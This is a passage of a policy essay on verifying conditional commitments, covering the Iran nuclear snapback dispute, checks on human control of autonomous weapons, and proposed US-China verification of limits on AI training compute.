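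The E3 answered that they had consistently kept their commitments. That claim is open to challenge, because in October 2023 they kept sanctions in place that they should have lifted then under the deal's timetable. They cited Iran's breaches as justification, and Iran justified those breaches by citing American and European ones.

Iran also says that the E3 skipped a step. Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a participant with a complaint could take it to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which had 15 days to resolve it unless they agreed to take longer. The E3 did this on 14 January 2020. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the participants extended the talks indefinitely within three weeks, and the talks never formally finished. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) concluded that the E3's snapback notification violated the dispute procedure. Iran also maintains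 that the history of that procedure began before the European complaint.

The E3 have the stronger argument on this point under Resolution 2231, which only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedure before they notify the Council. A sixth year of meetings also seems unlikely to have added much. But Iran's objection is stronger under the deal itself, because a participant was meant to notify the Council after the participants had tried and failed to resolve the dispute, and these participants had agreed to keep talking.

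Russia called the notification unlawful the day after the E3 sent it. Russia's representative told the Security Council in March 2026 that the E3 and the United States had "stripped themselves of the right to invoke the snapback" through their own violations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (2026). China blamed the American withdrawal for the whole crisis.

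This objection differed from the one in 2020. The E3 had never left the deal, so Russia and China had to argue that a state can forfeit its standing to trigger the snapback by its conduct while it remains in the deal. Under that rule, an accused state could block the snapback by showing that its accuser also fell short somewhere, which is usually possible in a deal with dozens of obligations. But without the rule, a state could break its own promises, wait for the other side to retaliate and then punish it for retaliating.

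The two countries add that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. This argument depends on the argument about standing. Under paragraph 9, the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned, so if the August notification was valid, the expiry Russia describes did not happen. If the notification was invalid, the countdown to the sanctions' return never began, and Russia's date is right.

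### What inspectors could settle

The deal's inspectors could measure uranium and publish their findings, so the E3, unlike the United States in the INF Treaty dispute, did not have to rely on secret intelligence. But the inspectors' findings were relevant to only some of the disputes.

| Dispute | Could the IAEA narrow it? |
|---|---|
| How much uranium Iran had enriched by May 2025 | Yes, it was still visiting the plants |
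| Where that uranium is now | Only if Iran lets inspectors back in |
| Whether the United States was still a participant in 2020 | No |
| Whether the E3 had forfeited their right | No |
| Whether Iran's breaches were a lawful response to others' | It could date them, but not judge them |

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the start of Iran's departures from the deal at 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the United States announced its exit. Iran therefore did not move first, but that does not settle whether it was entitled to move, or how far. Iran cannot enrich more uranium for the United States and less for France, so if the American exit justified any nuclear response, that response was bound to affect the states that had stayed. But the exit would not justify every response, and the E3 say that uranium enriched to 60% has no credible civilian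 use. A court could weigh these points, but inspectors can't. The IAEA's inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges but had no mandate to check whether Iran had received the economic benefits it was promised, and no comparable body measured those benefits.

Meanwhile the agency was losing sight of the facts it could once have established.

| From | What the agency could no longer see |
|---|---|
| 23 February 2021 | Centrifuge workshops, the heavy-water plant and supplies of uranium ore concentrate, after Iran ended all cooperation under the deal |
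| June 2022 | Anything its cameras and other equipment for monitoring the deal had recorded, after Iran removed them |
| 13 June 2025 | The enrichment plants and the uranium stockpile, after Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and inspections stopped |

The IAEA says the gap in the records of centrifuge production is permanent. Even with full access tomorrow, inspectors could not rule out that Iran had put some machines elsewhere. The uranium is a more urgent problem. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60% on the day of the attack. That day Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, and Iran later said it had moved the stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. The agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June,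 and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

So when the E3 acted in August, they had very little evidence about what Iran was doing at the time, but they had good evidence of its breaches up to the spring, and that was enough to trigger the snapback.

### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

The UN Secretariat put the sanctions lists back online after September 2025, which it had refused to do in 2020. The restored resolutions also brought back a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report on violations, but both need the cooperation of states that deny they exist. Council members could not agree on a chair for the committee, and the dispute delayed the appointment of chairs for all the Council's committees in 2026. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) quotes the Council's elected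 members as calling this the longest delay in its history. Diplomats said China and Russia also rejected all eight experts the Secretariat proposed in April.

On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The snapback terms drafted in 2015 kept the two governments from vetoing the return of the sanctions, but they could still veto measures to administer them, including the panel that was supposed to monitor them. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member. The United States claims that Russia has ignored them, and a Voice of America editorial cites attack helicopters that Moscow allegedly sent to Iran in January 2026. The Greek news site Enikos reports that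 France is considering a substitute for the panel outside the Council, modelled on the group that replaced the experts on North Korea. Such a group could publish violations, but Russia and China would have no more reason to listen to it than to the panel.

The restored sanctions did not get inspectors back into the bombed plants. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with more American and Israeli strikes on nuclear sites. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance in September, the day before the Western powers pushed again to revive the sanctions committee. *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026) reports that inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power station that month. But Iran has not let them into the sites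 bombed in June 2025, and they have never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had planned to visit on the day Israel attacked that June.

*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that by November the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The agency lacked access, so this does not show that Iran has diverted anything. The dispute has shifted from who broke the deal first to who ended the inspections. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report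 by the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

### What the design achieved and what it cost

The snapback's drafters wanted to stop any permanent member of the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions on a state that broke the deal, and they succeeded. In 2025 the sanctions returned on schedule despite the objections of two permanent members. Few international agreements have a penalty that the accused state and its allies cannot block.

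The drawback was that a weak accusation could have restored the sanctions in the same way. Even if Iran had kept its uranium stockpile within the deal's limit in 2025, France could have declared its belief that Iran was cheating, vetoed the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and restored every one of them. Iran's breaches were large and well documented in both 2020 and 2025, so neither case involved a weak accusation. The United States failed in 2020 because other states denied that it was still a participant in the deal, so its failure does not show that the procedure would have stopped a recognized participant with poor evidence.

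An accuser also had reasons to wait that had little to do with the evidence. The snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once, which was a poor response to a stockpile 72 kilograms over the limit in 2019, and Iran had promised to retaliate. In an invented example, if the restored sanctions are worth 5 to the accuser and Iran's remaining cooperation, which it would end in response, is worth 8, the accuser does nothing. If the cooperation collapses for some other reason and is worth only 1, the accuser acts, even if the violation is no worse than before. This fits the timing in 2025, when the inspectors had already left and the right to trigger the snapback was about to expire. The E3 say they acted because diplomacy had failed, and both explanations may be true.

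Requiring the IAEA to confirm a breach before the snapback clock started would have kept baseless accusations from triggering it. This would not have delayed the E3, who could have cited agency reports at any time since 2019. But it would have given Iran a reason to expel inspectors before they could confirm anything, unless refusing access also counted as a breach. It also would not have settled the arguments about who had standing and who breached first.

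The arguments over the accusers' right to act had the greatest practical effect. An accuser can win a snapback vote without persuading other states, but it then needs them to seize cargoes, freeze accounts and refuse arms sales. Russia and China had already rejected that right before the vote, and they have treated the sanctions as void ever since.

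## Restraint on autonomous weapons that depends on a rival's restraint

If two rivals each promised to keep a human in control of their weapons as long as the other did, inspectors would have nothing to measure comparable to the uranium they could weigh in Iran. In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). The person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not autonomous in this sense if a person still chooses its targets.

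In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann writes that speed is probably the strongest military reason for removing the human operator. A remote operator loses seconds to the communication link and perhaps minutes to thinking, while an onboard computer could react in a fraction of a second. Against an equally capable enemy, the slower side might lose its weapons before they fired. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that an autonomous weapon can also keep working where the operator's signal is lost. A state that kept humans in control while its rival did not could therefore be at a disadvantage in battle.

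### Why a rival cannot see who is in control

Around 40 countries had armed drones in 2024. The same aircraft, cameras and missiles could be used for remote-controlled or autonomous attacks, depending on whether the software waits for a human command. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann describe weapons that might find, track and rank targets by themselves, then wait only for a "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting.

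Armed forces would almost certainly refuse to let foreign inspectors read that software. Even if they agreed, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left, so Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a weapon can't attack by itself. Russia had a similar worry about the American launchers in Romania and Poland, but crews would have had to install missing hardware in those launchers as well as software, while a drone might need no new hardware.

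The two rivals might also disagree about what counts as human control. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator has to move a cursor over a target, or can just say "go" when the machine offers only one group of targets. Suppose B's operator approves a list of 50 targets with one press of a button. A and B could sincerely disagree about whether that is human control, even if A had seen the software.

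### What the United States has said about its rivals

The clearest official American statement linking autonomy to rivals is in the military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require American forces "to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported on it that June, in a story NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

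This resembles a very loose releasing trigger. It depends on how good the adversaries' AI is, which they could improve while keeping a human in charge of every attack. The doctrine would then not reward their restraint. The quoted sentence also sets no threshold and does not specify who decides, and "may require" does not commit the United States to anything.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, accuses unnamed competitors of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It gives this as one reason for adopting military AI faster, but offers no evidence. The memorandum requires American military AI to be controllable, and it does not make human control depend on what competitors do. But a government that already believes its rivals have abandoned human oversight is unlikely to feel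 bound by a promise that depends on their maintaining it.

The United States has promised less restraint on autonomous weapons than many people assume, which leaves less to release it from if a rival shows no restraint. The governing policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in 2023. It requires a review of autonomous weapons and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons. In February 2021 an American colonel working on defences against drones said that American policy required a human in the decision to fire. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, replied that he was "simply wrong". If American officers can misread a public American policy,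 a foreign government trying to judge whether the United States is keeping humans in control has little hope of doing better.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaking a promise. Trump's memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed in September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

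Meanwhile, the armed forces are preparing to use many more of these systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Two months later, an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

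Congress may define the American rule more precisely. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It still endorses lethal autonomous weapons. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November and that the bill's prospects were uncertain.

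### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

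The passage doesn't provide for inspections, data exchange or any other means of checking. It also isn't a conditional commitment, because neither president said that his country's restraint depended on the other's. If one government came to believe that the other had automated its nuclear forces, the statement would give it no procedure for complaining and no stated right to automate its own.

Checking would be exceptionally hard because a state would have to show how a launch order reaches its missiles, which an enemy would also need to know to block the order. A check after a strike might be useful for drones but would come too late for nuclear weapons. The wording also allows AI to recommend a launch to a president who has only minutes to decide. The Senate draft similarly would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from helping to target one.

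The statement may hold anyway, because neither leader has an obvious reason to let a computer start a nuclear war. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan said the statement did not arise from any fear that either country was about to hand over control. He called human control "a good place to start". It was an easy place to start because, on his account, neither side was giving up anything it had planned to do. Both sides expect autonomy in drones and missiles to help them win, so the statement is weak evidence that they would keep a similar promise about conventional weapons.

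### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for experts to develop an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The experts had agreed on possible elements of the instrument before the conference.

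Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could block the approach. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiating an instrument. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, but a government that will limit its autonomous weapons only if its main rivals do would gain little from a treaty those rivals had not joined.

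Verification has received surprisingly little attention in the debate over autonomous weapons. Altmann noted this in 2024 and pointed out that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. But if diplomats agree on a text before working out how to verify compliance, the states most worried about being cheated may refuse to ratify it.

### A sealed record of every attack

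Gubrud and Altmann's answer is to give up on checking what a weapon could do and to check afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. Their treaty would ban autonomous attacks but allow remotely controlled weapons. It would make an exception for supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells, which leave no time for a human decision. Every other attack by an uncrewed weapon would leave a record:

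1. The operator and the commander identify themselves with personal codes, which could be held in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. The control station records the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. The weapon records its own firing. The state keeps both records.
2. A "glass box" at the control station, with hardware and software that anyone may examine, computes a hash of the station's record. It stores the hash with the time of the command to attack.
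3. The station sends this entry to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically download the entries and check that the boxes are working and properly installed.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the full record of an attack that someone has challenged or that it has picked at random. It computes the hash again and compares the result with the one it already holds.

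A hash is a short code computed from a file of any length. With the widely used function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing one bit of an hour of video would change the code just as much, and nobody could reconstruct the video from the code. The state therefore commits itself to one version of events without showing it to anyone.

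If the codes match, the organisation knows that the state has not altered the record since the glass box sealed it. If the command also came before the shot, and the station's entry is in the weapon's box, the station and the weapon were in contact at the time of the attack. An honest state can therefore answer a false accusation without ever showing its software. This also reduces the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors see no footage until it has lost most of its military value.

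Someone who stole the organisation's database could learn from the time stamps how often a control station attacked and at what hours, unless the state had encrypted them. Gubrud and Altmann believe a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of unencrypted time stamps.

### Where the records fail

A matching hash shows that a record is unaltered, which is not the same as showing that a human chose the target.

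| What happened | What the organisation finds |
|---|---|
| A person chose the target, and the state kept the record | A matching hash |
| The state edited the video afterwards | A hash that does not match |
| Software chose the target, and a person pressed the button without looking | A matching hash |
| Enemy fire destroyed the control station's files | An entry, but no record to compare with it |
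| The weapon attacked by itself, and no glass box recorded it | Nothing |

The glass box seals whatever it receives, including a staged video or a software-generated command. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. The second box makes forgery harder, because a false record would have to fit the weapon's own data and timing.

A real operator who approves every target may be a bigger problem than forged evidence of an operator. Suppose software proposes 60 targets in ten minutes and the operator accepts them all. The hashes will match, and the records will show one decision every ten seconds. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could use the video to judge whether ten seconds was long enough to do that, but the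 state might disagree.

Records would often go missing in a war, and a state could hide violations among the losses. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are autonomous, violate the agreement and leave no usable record. If combat and equipment faults destroy 5% of the other 980 records, another 49 will be missing, so only 20 of the 69 missing records (29%) conceal a violation. If only 0.5% were lost, the share would be about 80%. A treaty could reasonably treat a missing record as a breach at the lower loss rate but not at the higher one.

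Current American practice suggests that the Pentagon will not keep good records unless it is required to. Altmann says that armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so the extra cost would be negligible. But when a congressional watchdog surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of those projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The Senate draft's requirement to keep targeting records would provide much of the data the scheme needs, but it would not require the Pentagon to give anyone the hashes.

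Most attacks would never face a challenge, so the organisation would have to rely on random checks. If it opens a fraction *f* of the records, and *n* of them would reveal a violation, its chance of opening at least one of those is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* at 2%, the chance is 18% for 10 violations and 87% for 100. Random checks are therefore much better at catching frequent violations than occasional ones. But the organisation can check only the entries it has received. It would discover an attack that left no entry only if someone challenged it, and they would need to know which state's weapon was responsible and have some reason for suspicion. Altmann suggests two clues: a reaction too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control.

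Delay also makes it harder to base a promise on a rival's conduct. Altmann expects the organisation to wait months for the records, though probably not much more than a year. If A suspects B on the first day of a war, A must either keep its own operators in control until the records arrive or abandon the promise on suspicion alone. In peacetime there are no attacks to record, so B could prepare an autonomous mode for its whole fleet and leave no entries until it switched the mode on.

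Gubrud and Altmann recognise this danger, but reply that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in autonomous operation, which would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they add that national intelligence should reveal any prohibited activity large enough to threaten another state's security. They are probably right about a large test of swarming aircraft. Their argument is less convincing for software that engineers can test in simulation, or in ordinary exercises with an operator at the controls. Altmann himself says that researchers have yet to study systematically how states might cheat and how to stop them.

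### Counting weapons and watching how they behave

An agreement could avoid the software problem by limiting something visible. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for security and verification. Bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points for missiles are visible from the outside, so inspectors could look for them on bases and at exercises, as they did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. But he considers such a ban unattainable, because too many countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

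A limit on numbers would be less ambitious. If A and B could each keep 1,000 armed drones, each would know, without checking the other's software, that at most 1,000 of the other's drones could become autonomous overnight. As a modest first step, Altmann proposes that states exchange photographs and the dimensions of their uncrewed weapons and accept inspections of their bases.

The best objection is that the most worrying drones may be the easiest to hide. An inspector can count large aircraft on a runway, but a warehouse could hold thousands of small drones, and a factory that makes civilian drones could also make military ones. Governments also want large numbers of these drones. The American budget request for 2027 includes $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative, according to Legal 500. A limit high enough to allow such plans would reassure no one, and a much lower one would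 require states to give up weapons they are now rushing to buy.

States could instead monitor conduct on the battlefield, using the clues that Altmann lists, without access to the other side's bases. A drone that kept pursuing moving targets after jamming had cut its radio link would also look suspicious, though its operator might be guiding it through a fibre-optic cable. A state could disguise autonomous weapons by programming them to pause for as long as a human would, but they would then lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive. Even an imperfect check would therefore reduce the benefit of cheating, although a rival could use it only once fighting had begun.

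### Norms without inspectors

States respect some weapons bans without verification. Gubrud and Altmann's examples are the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind. They would like officers likewise to learn that a human must decide on every use of force, and they would hold soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them. They also point to the private monitors who track compliance with the bans on landmines and cluster bombs. Such a norm does not depend on a rival's behaviour, so a state can follow it without knowing what its rivals are doing.

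Armies gave up little by accepting the bans on bullets and lasers, however, because they had other ways to achieve the same military ends. Violations also tend to leave evidence in the victims' wounds. A missile makes the same crater whether a person or a program chose the target, and the side that lets the program choose may win the engagement. Altmann warned in 2024 that once one important state deployed autonomous weapons, others might follow for fear of falling behind. He thought then that no weapons could yet search an area for targets, apart from early models that armies may have used in Libya and Ukraine. By November 2026, Reuters was reporting concerns about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Khaama Press.

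## Limits on AI development between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have no agreement to limit its development.

Both agreements date from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "communication channel for SI incidents". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses it for AI in general. The Chinese version, given in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "AI" in both names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They also differ on whether the next exchange would take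 place "by" or "in" November.

China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt that wording. The difference is harmless while the two governments only talk, but if they based obligations on the wording, one of them could argue that "super intelligence" covered only the most advanced systems.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed the direct channel for alerts.

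That channel is the nearest thing to a conditional commitment, since a serious incident is supposed to trigger a warning. But the governments have not said publicly what counts as serious, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Often only the government whose model caused the incident would know about it, so the other could not tell whether the absence of a warning meant that nothing had happened. An incident that reached foreign computers would be easier to notice.

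Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The newsletter Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) found little new in the Chinese account except an intention to write an action plan for the whole relationship, and the US government had not yet issued its own account. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue.

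The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. A deal between two countries might not count as globalist, but a limit on training would be a form of the control he said the United States opposes.

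In a television interview, Bessent described the only specific result of the talks. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A commander who orders an attack and lets the weapons choose their targets would satisfy the second version but arguably not the first. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains either version, so nobody can look up which one the presidents accepted. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

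| What they announced | Is it conditional? | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | No | Yes, because both attend |
| Alerts about serious incidents | Yes, an incident triggers an alert | Only if the incident shows up abroad |
| Humans involved in major military operations | Not as Bessent described it | No agreed method |
| "Joint guardrails" | Not known | Not known |

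### Proposals for slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable option to slow down, so that rivals could reduce the pace of frontier AI development and confirm that the others were doing the same. Nobody would have to use this option, but it would exist only if someone had already built the means of checking. Governments that waited for a crisis before starting to build it would have to either trust each other to slow down or continue at the same pace.

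Amodei, who wants the United States to seek cooperation with China, has proposed a more specific measure, a speed limit that would reportedly make American developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If China did not match this, American companies could lose up to three months of their lead with each new generation of models. They would probably lose less, because their researchers could keep working with the previous model.

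China would find it very hard to check such a waiting period, which starts when a company finishes a model and forbids one particular use of it. That use might look like ordinary programming. Evaluators embedded in an American company could investigate, but China would have to trust their reports and admit similar evaluators to its own companies. A large training run is easier to check from outside because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so most proposals for international limits start with training compute.

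### How one side could check a limit on training

A hypothetical clause might read, "Each side keeps its training runs below 10^25 FLOP while the other does." A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 of them poses systemic risk. Training the best current models took far more, so this would be a severe limit. B's breach would release A from its commitment, so it is a releasing trigger, as in the example of A and B at the start.

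The clause needs to define a run. Otherwise B could train a model to just under the limit, then continue training it in a "new" run. The limit should apply to all the computing used to make a model, including the computing used for any earlier models it was built from.

A training run's total computation is the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time they run. So A has to find out how many chips B has and what B used them for.

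**Declared chips.** B would give A a list of its AI chips and their locations. A could compare the list with production, since few factories can make the most advanced chips and their sales records show roughly how many exist. American policy is making this comparison harder by encouraging China to make more chips at home, for which Washington has no sales records. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The new rules also limit Chinese companies' ability to have chips made by Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Sinocism. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips that they could still buy under licence, as they tried to build up their own supply (The Straits Times).

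On-site inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the list, look for undeclared equipment, and leave seals and cameras behind, as nuclear inspectors do. They would learn which chips were in the building, but little about what those chips had computed before the inspection.

A meter on a data centre's electricity supply shows roughly how hard the centre is working and whether it draws more power than its declared chips should. Network traffic is a better guide to the kind of work, because thousands of chips training one model have to exchange updates constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions without contacting the rest. The two countries could therefore agree to limit the data that flows between groups of chips and put monitors on the cables. This check may become less effective as training methods need less communication. In 2023 Google DeepMind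 researchers described a method called DiLoCo that needed 500 times less communication between eight groups of chips than the usual method, although they tested it only on small models.

**Re-running logged work.** B could log everything its declared chips did, split the log into short segments, and give A a hash of each one. As with the sealed records of drone attacks, B could not change the log afterwards. A would then pick segments at random, and B would give the starting model, data and settings for each one to a data centre that both sides trusted. The data centre would repeat the work and compare the result with the hash. Because each training segment starts from the model that the previous one produced, the data centre could also use these records to add up the total for each model. It would tell A only whether the segment matched and whether the total was under the limit.

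Yonadav Shavit set out an early version of this scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's record.

| Method | What exists now | What someone still has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Manufacturers' and buyers' records | A shared register, and a count of chips already sold or smuggled |
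| Site inspection | Seals, cameras and trained inspectors in the nuclear field | Procedures for data centres, and permission to enter |
| Power monitoring | Meters, satellite and thermal images | Tests of how easily a data centre can disguise its work |
| Network monitoring | Ordinary equipment for recording traffic | Monitors that both sides trust and neither can tamper with |
| Re-running logged work | Small research demonstrations | Repeatable training software and the joint data centre |

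Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different results. The hashes would not match, so an accurate log could fail the test. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this slows the computation somewhat. Alternatively, the data centre could compare the results instead of their hashes and accept small differences, but B might learn to hide false work inside that tolerance. Congyu Fang and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that an earlier scheme for proving how a developer had trained a model was open to forgery.

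### Ten thousand undeclared chips

Suppose B leaves 10,000 chips off its list. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. In 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

B has reached the limit in a month at a site that A has never seen. With chips like the H100, the site would draw about 14 megawatts including cooling, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. The building would be easy to see in satellite images, but an analyst would have to pick it out from thousands of warehouses and factories that use as much power.

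Production records might not reveal the gap either. If B owns a million chips, 10,000 are only 1% of them, so A's estimate of B's stock would have to be accurate to well under 1%, after allowing for smuggling, breakage and factories that A can't enter.

How serious this is depends on the limit. Suppose A's intelligence services have a 10% chance of finding the hidden site in any given month:

| Limit | Time 10,000 hidden chips need to reach it | Chance that A finds the site first |
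|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 10% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 64% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | Nearly 100% |

Hidden sites are therefore a strong objection only to a strict limit. To reach 10^27 FLOP within ten months, B would have to hide about 100,000 chips drawing 140 megawatts. A stricter limit needs closer monitoring, as in Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example. But a loose limit leaves both sides free to build much more capable models.

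B could also divide its hidden chips among several smaller sites and train with a method like DiLoCo. Each site would be harder to spot, but more people would know about the project, and any of them might reveal it. Informants are more useful than satellites for detecting such a project.

### Three hundred checks of the log

B might instead hide the forbidden run in its declared data centres by recording it as ordinary service to users. A million chips working at the same rate perform about 10^27 FLOP in 30 days, so B would have to falsify about 1% of its log to conceal a run of 10^25. If the joint data centre checks 300 segments at random, the chance that it picks at least one false segment is

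1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This holds for a log of any length, as long as A chooses the segments to check after B has handed over the hashes. The chance of detection depends heavily on the share of segments that are false. If B falsifies only 0.1% of them, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding a false one, and A would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

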